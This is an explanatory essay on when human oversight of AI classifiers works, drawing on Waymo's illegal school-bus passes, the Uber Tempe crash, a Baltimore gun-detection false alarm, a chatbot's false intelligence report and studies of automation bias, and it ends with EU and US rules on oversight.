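Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five passes may not have had the fix, because Waymo was still distributing it until 17 November.

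The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. On 24 November, the federal regulator asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service.

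Waymo and the school district were still collecting evidence after the fix. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and tested them with seven buses from different manufacturers. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that the company met with the district that month to discuss collecting data on various light patterns and conditions.

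The next case involved a remote agent. The account below is based on *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

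The uncertainty was about the state of a known object, so adding a new class would not have helped. The agent could have determined the bus's state from a clear view of its lights or stop arms. The preliminary report does not explain why the agent got it wrong, but four cars had just driven past the bus, which may have made it look inactive.

The cause of the error also differed from the one in the recall. The recalled software moved off because it calculated that it was blocking the bus. In January the car correctly stopped and stayed where it was until a person's answer led it to pass the bus, which was a violation. The November fix could therefore have worked exactly as Waymo described and still not have prevented this pass.

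On 6 November 2026 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo reported the fix complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

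Both statements can be true. NHTSA gave no monthly figures, and most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. The period after the fix is also much longer than the period before it, so it could contain most of the incidents even if the rate dropped. The rate in Austin probably did drop at first. The total there rose from 19 in November to about two dozen in early January, roughly five more in seven weeks, although those weeks included school holidays. However, a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, and schools have been closed for part of the time since March.

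NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, and the NTSB's investigation is also unfinished. When the NTSB began investigating in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the work could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean finishing in early 2027.

### Keeping a check until the update is proven

After an update is installed on every car, engineers still need many encounters with the situation it was meant to fix to learn whether it works. If the system handles n independent encounters without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred stops in a parking lot without a failure would therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

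Showing that a car illegally passes a school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of such encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, the test would take ten weeks, and somebody would have to check every encounter. Waymo received at least four more violations in Austin after the November update, according to CBS News.

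Until then, engineers need another way to limit the harm. They can run the new version in the background while the old one or an operator still decides, and compare the answers. They can keep flagging the objects that the update was supposed to handle. Or they can rely on a safe default, as the school district asked Waymo to do.

For a car that has already stopped, the safe default is to stay there until the bus's stop arms fold back. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only if the chance that the signals are active is below 0.1%. One agent's "No" is enough only if such answers are wrong less than once in a thousand. Staying put isn't always safest, as in the earlier example of a car that stops on a motorway.

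### Agents who answer questions

Remote assistance lets a small staff serve many vehicles, because each agent deals with a car only when its software sends a request. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per agent per hour. If every ride led to one request and each request took 30 seconds, an agent would be busy for an average of 17 minutes an hour, and for longer during rush hours.

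*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies that answered the senator's questions in 2026 refused to disclose how often agents intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate an agent's workload or calculate when retraining would pay for itself.

The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. The table combines the report's figures with the locations the companies gave in their collected letters, the first of which is Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

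| Company | Agents' location | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Not given |
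| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office treats these delays as a safety risk, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most of these agents, though, look at a scene and send advice instead of driving, and the companies say a vehicle may reject that advice. The agents take much longer to react than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". A car at 35 mph covers about 8 metres during a half-second round trip, but 78 metres if the answer takes five seconds. An agent can therefore help a car that has stopped or is moving slowly, but can't respond in time to help one that is about to hit something.

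Latency probably doesn't explain the wrong answer in Austin either. The agent was in Michigan, the car was standing still, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

Short tasks don't prevent fatigue. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano describes 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's agents work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company published accuracy figures that would show whether the difference matters.

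### The operator in Tempe

An agent who answers requests can't help if the software never sends one. A person who supervises continuously can, in principle, notice an object the software has misjudged. But this requires one person per vehicle, so Waymo would need up to 3,000 people at a time instead of 70. Continuous attention is also hard to sustain, as the drivers in the Volvo test showed.

Both weaknesses appeared in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report on the collision:

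| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | A stationary object outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
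| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. But every time the software changed her label, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated her steady walk across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or travelling parallel to the car. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

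The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its response for one second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless braking for false detections. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about their complacency.

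Herzberg and her bicycle were an odd combination of two known classes, so they did not need a new one. Even so, a label that changes several times in three seconds is a strong sign that the classifier has not recognised the object. A remote agent would have been little help, since an answer that takes "a matter of seconds" would have arrived around the time of the impact. The software could instead have used the changing label as a flag to trigger the safe default directly, slowing the car while the object remained unidentified. The classifier could then have been retrained offline, with the recordings as examples.

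### Learning from operators' answers

Answers that operators give in real time can also serve as labels for retraining. Motional's letter describes how driving plans that agents have reviewed for its robotaxis can become training data. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. After improvements to how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share is about 6%. A drop like this would be expected if the cars needed less help with these obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

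The gain is easier to measure with wildlife cameras. In *Iterative human and automated identification of wildlife images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to label the pictures it could identify with high confidence and had people label the rest. They then retrained the classifier on both sets of labels and repeated the process as new pictures came in. The system reached about 90% accuracy with about a fifth of the human labels that existing approaches needed.

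Some methods use operators' answers before the next release. One is to adjust the flagging threshold, as described earlier, but this changes only which objects people see. A system can also change the labels by comparing a new image with the average features of each class. In *Distance-Based Image Classification*, Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) added classes without retraining by computing an average for each new one. With a distance measure learned from 1,000 classes, their method sorted photographs into 10,000 classes about as well as the best methods of the time.

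At the checkpoint, officers could open a few of the gadgets and the software could store their average. If the next gadget lies 2 units from that average and 5 from the hair dryer average, the software gives it the new label. This leaves the network unchanged but can still cause new errors. For example, a hair dryer that lies 3 units from its own class average and 2.5 from the gadget average would now get the wrong label.

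An operator who accepts or overrides a label often gives only a yes or a no. Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* that this can be enough to adapt a network while it is in use. People said whether selected labels were correct, and the method adjusted the network to favour the labels they approved. It also learned from images on which the network's predictions were stable. The method was 13.3 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods. The tests used known classes whose appearance had changed, so the method would help with darkened scans but would not create a class for the gadget. If the network changes after every few answers, operators are also using a version that nobody has tested.

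When software reuses an officer's answer, it repeats any mistake in it. Suppose officers correctly identify an unfamiliar gadget 90% of the time, and it turns up 40 times a day. If they review each one separately, they make about four mistakes a day. If the software applies the first officer's answer to all the others, the average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 10% chance that every gadget gets the wrong label until somebody notices. Taking the majority of three officers' answers lowers that chance to 2.8%, provided their errors are independent, which they won't be if the gadget's shape misleads everyone in the same way.

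Checking a label against later evidence protects against errors better than collecting more opinions does. If software had learned from the agent's answer on 12 January, it would have stored a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as an example of inactive signals. The bus's cameras recorded what happened, and an annotator with that footage could have corrected the label before training.

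## What an operator needs for an override to work

An operator who correctly decides that a label is wrong has not yet prevented any harm. The decision also has to stop or change what happens next, which requires five conditions:

1. Evidence: the operator has information about the object beyond the machine's label.
2. Time: the operator can decide, and others can act on the decision, before the harm occurs.
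3. Competence: the operator can interpret the evidence and knows how the software tends to fail.
4. Authority: the rules let the operator decide, and nobody else reverses the decision without consulting them.
5. A channel: the decision reaches everyone who would otherwise act on the label.

An override can fail if any one of the five conditions is not met. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59%.

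### The first four conditions

Evidence beyond the label can come from another sensor, a search of the bag or general knowledge. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The computer showed only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned, using knowledge he could not have got from the screen, that a real first strike would be much larger. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop presumably imagine someone like him.

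The time condition can be written as

time to notice + time to decide + time to send the decision + time to act on it < time until harm

A safe default gives the operator more time to decide. A bag does no harm while an officer holds it, so the officer can take as long as the search requires. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no safe default.

Operators can also run short of time when there are too few of them. According to Keating, the US military used Maven, a command system made by Palantir, to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran in 2026. Checking each target for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. In the Gaza war, according to +972 Magazine, Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, although the army disputed this account. Keating cites the same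 reporting for an error rate of up to 10%.

Competence depends on the task as well as the person's experience. Very experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, so an employer can't infer from a job title that someone will catch the software's mistakes.

Operators can have formal authority to override a classifier but be unable to use it in practice. At airport security, every bag an officer holds delays passengers, while a threat that gets through may never be discovered. If supervisors count only the delays, officers will learn to accept the classifier's result.

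### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. He had a packet of crisps. Omnilert, software that searches the school's camera images for guns, raised an alarm. Omnilert's reviewers thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district within seconds, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

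Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
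| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet.

The officials who cancelled the alert met the first four conditions. They had an image and a short video, they needed no more than two minutes, the district had trained them, and its rules authorised them to decide. Police were not supposed to act on a cancelled alert. The principal received alerts only "for awareness purposes", but she could still contact the officer at her school without any check that the alert was still active.

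Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation text. The principal said she noticed the cancellation text only after police told her the school grounds were clear. Investigators also could not verify that administrators had attended the training the district described, because nobody supplied attendance logs.

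Long distribution lists make this failure more likely. If each recipient has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person still believes the alert is active is 14% with three recipients and 54% with 15. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. Police could check an alert's status before sending officers. The principal made her report 11 minutes after the cancellation, so a single check would have shown that the alert was no longer active. The inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News.

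The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the crisp packet itself. Omnilert had blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it. Retraining the classifier to recognise crisp packets might therefore do little to prevent similar alarms, since a phone held at the same angle could presumably trigger one too. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so reviewers have to cancel nearly all of them.

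Allen and three other students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims. They allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer without acknowledging the cancellation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. They also allege that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

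The claim that she overrode the cancellation differs from the inspector general's account, in which she missed it. A clearer message might have prevented the police response if the channel failed and she missed the cancellation, but not if she saw it and reported the alert anyway, because the problem would then have been authority. Omnilert said in response to the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but cancelling an alert in its software does not stop anyone from making a phone call.

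### A ship's cargo

In spring 2026, US officials caught an AI error in time, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A military intelligence report had falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air.

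The claim came from a chatbot that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report. Officials stopped the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence and discovered the error. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and its account relies on four unnamed sources.

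The finished report gave commanders the chatbot's conclusion in a familiar format. The officials who caught the error went back to the evidence and could still reach the people who were about to act. Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the error was discovered, so it is unclear whether a routine check caught it or someone happened to get suspicious. In Baltimore, the reviewers were also right, but their decision did not reach the officers who acted.

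The ship's cargo is more like the hidden state of a familiar object than a novel object, and a chatbot does not choose from a fixed list of classes. The case is still relevant to operators because people can pass on a machine's label without any sign of where it came from. A report would be easier to check if it named the chatbot and linked its conclusion to the original documents. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster, according to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. CNN's sources also warned that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

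A correct warning apparently did not reach the people who needed it before the US struck an Iranian school on the first day of the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two main failures, which were that the military missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its computer systems did not exchange information. Sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame people for the strike. Even if they are right, better-connected systems might have prevented the strike.

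### Advice, veto and command

An operator's decision can be advice, a veto or a command. The machine may act against advice but must carry out a command. A veto stops an action but can't start one.

| | Errors it prevents | Errors it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Human mistakes that the machine detects | The machine rejects good advice, or follows bad advice that it can't check |
| Veto | Wrong actions that the operator notices in time | The machine fails to act when it should, or the operator stops a correct action |
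| Command | The machine's refusal of a correct override | Any mistake the operator makes |

Interiano states that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a remote agent's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If no one answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. May Mobility states in its letter that its software must approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it.

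Suppose remote agents answer 1,000 requests and get 2% wrong. If their answers are advice, and the vehicles' software rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, then 10 wrong answers take effect and the software rejects 49 right ones. If the answers are commands, the software rejects none, so all 20 wrong answers take effect. Advice is better if following a wrong answer is more than 4.9 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which seems likely if rejection only makes a vehicle wait.

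A vehicle is least able to reject a wrong answer when its software can't interpret the scene, which is often why it asked for help. It may then have no basis for rejecting the operator's advice, and advice it can't check has the same effect as a command. In the Austin case, the car accepted a wrong answer about a school bus and drove past the bus.

The cancellation in Baltimore was meant as a veto, which offers no protection when the software misses a real weapon. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025, so there was no alert for anyone to review.

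How binding an operator's decision is could depend on whether it moves the machine to its safe default or away from it. If the safe default has few drawbacks, the machine should have to obey a decision to move to it. A decision to leave the safe default, such as telling a stopped car to proceed, should require either evidence that the machine can check or a second person's agreement.

### Trials of remedies

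Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the classifier's label can reduce the label's influence. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

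If a machine is right 95% of the time and officers reject an extra 5% of right and wrong verdicts alike, they lose 19 correct verdicts for each wrong one they stop. Agreeing with the machine less often helps only if officers get better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, or if the machine is wrong more than half the time, as it might be on novel objects.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested 199 people with several designs that made them think before relying on an AI, including one that asked for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an airport might have trouble persuading officers to use them.

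Showing operators an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from displaying an AI's confidence, but McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, found one among 30 pilots using an aid for handling ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change with the situation had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. For a novel object, the display would have to include the novelty score, because a softmax value of 95% would only reassure the officer.

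Researchers can test an AI's explanations by giving people a model that is systematically wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray the model had relied on. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

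| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighted areas could have shown that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, but most clinicians apparently did not use them to notice this.

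The evidence for a second reviewer is better, though it comes from ordinary medical images. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled studies of breast screening in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*. When two people read each mammogram and a further step settled their disagreements, the odds of detecting cancer rose by 2% to 15% (95% confidence interval), and the odds of recalling a woman for more tests fell by 4% to 8%.

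Two officers who each miss 20% of threats would both miss 4% if their errors were independent, but about 10% if their error consistency were 0.4, as in the earlier example of an officer and a classifier. A second review of every flag at the lower threshold would take another 42 hours a day. An airport could save much of that time by using the second officer only when the first wants to release a bag despite specific evidence of danger.

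Planted test cases let operators see the classifier fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to control a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail on rare occasions during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some of their checking was still insufficient.

Planting test images may also counter the prevalence effect by making threats less rare. In the checkpoint example, about one of the 5,090 daily flags is a dangerous novel object. Adding 50 dangerous test images a day would raise the share of threats to 1% and add 25 minutes of review. Raising the share to 50%, as in some laboratory experiments, would add about 42 hours of review a day. The software must also mark each test image as a test as soon as the officer has answered, so that nobody calls the police about it.

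### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

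These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including many in policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

Article 14 does not directly cover several of the systems discussed here. The Act excludes AI used solely for military purposes. For cars and aviation security equipment, it leaves the detailed rules to separate legislation, whose drafters must take the Act's requirements into account. Where Article 14 does apply, it covers evidence, competence and authority more fully than time or the channel. A system like Baltimore's could let trained staff cancel an alert, as the article requires, and still leave police unaware of the cancellation.

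US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. It does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, where operators have the least time to intervene.

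The directive would not have covered the chatbot in the ship case because it was not part of a weapon. Under the Pentagon's general AI principles, systems should be traceable and governable, but according to Schuler, CNN found that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### Whether oversight mainly shifts blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that operators often take the blame for failures of systems they had little control over. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually.

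The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, however, criticised both her distraction and Uber's supervision.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) extends the criticism to law. Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift responsibility from agencies and suppliers to frontline staff. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

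People sometimes catch serious errors. In Baltimore, district staff rejected an image that both the software and the company's reviewers had accepted. Officials also stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Without these people, the wrong label would have stood. Human review is especially important when a classifier can't name a novel object correctly, because someone has to be able to declare it unknown. But in both cases people had also passed the error along earlier, and two cases are too few to show how often human review succeeds.

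Oversight duties also do not have to place the blame on operators. The EU Act puts its main obligations on providers and on the organisations that use their systems. Both can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. That answers part of Green's objection about responsibility, but a fine for poor oversight does not show that good oversight is possible, so his demand for evidence still applies. An airport could provide that evidence by planting novel objects and comparing its officers' decisions with the results of accepting every label and of opening every flagged bag.

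Responsibility could then fall on whoever was able to provide the missing condition. The officer is at fault for ignoring a clear wire on the scan, and the airport for allowing ten seconds for a decision that takes a minute.
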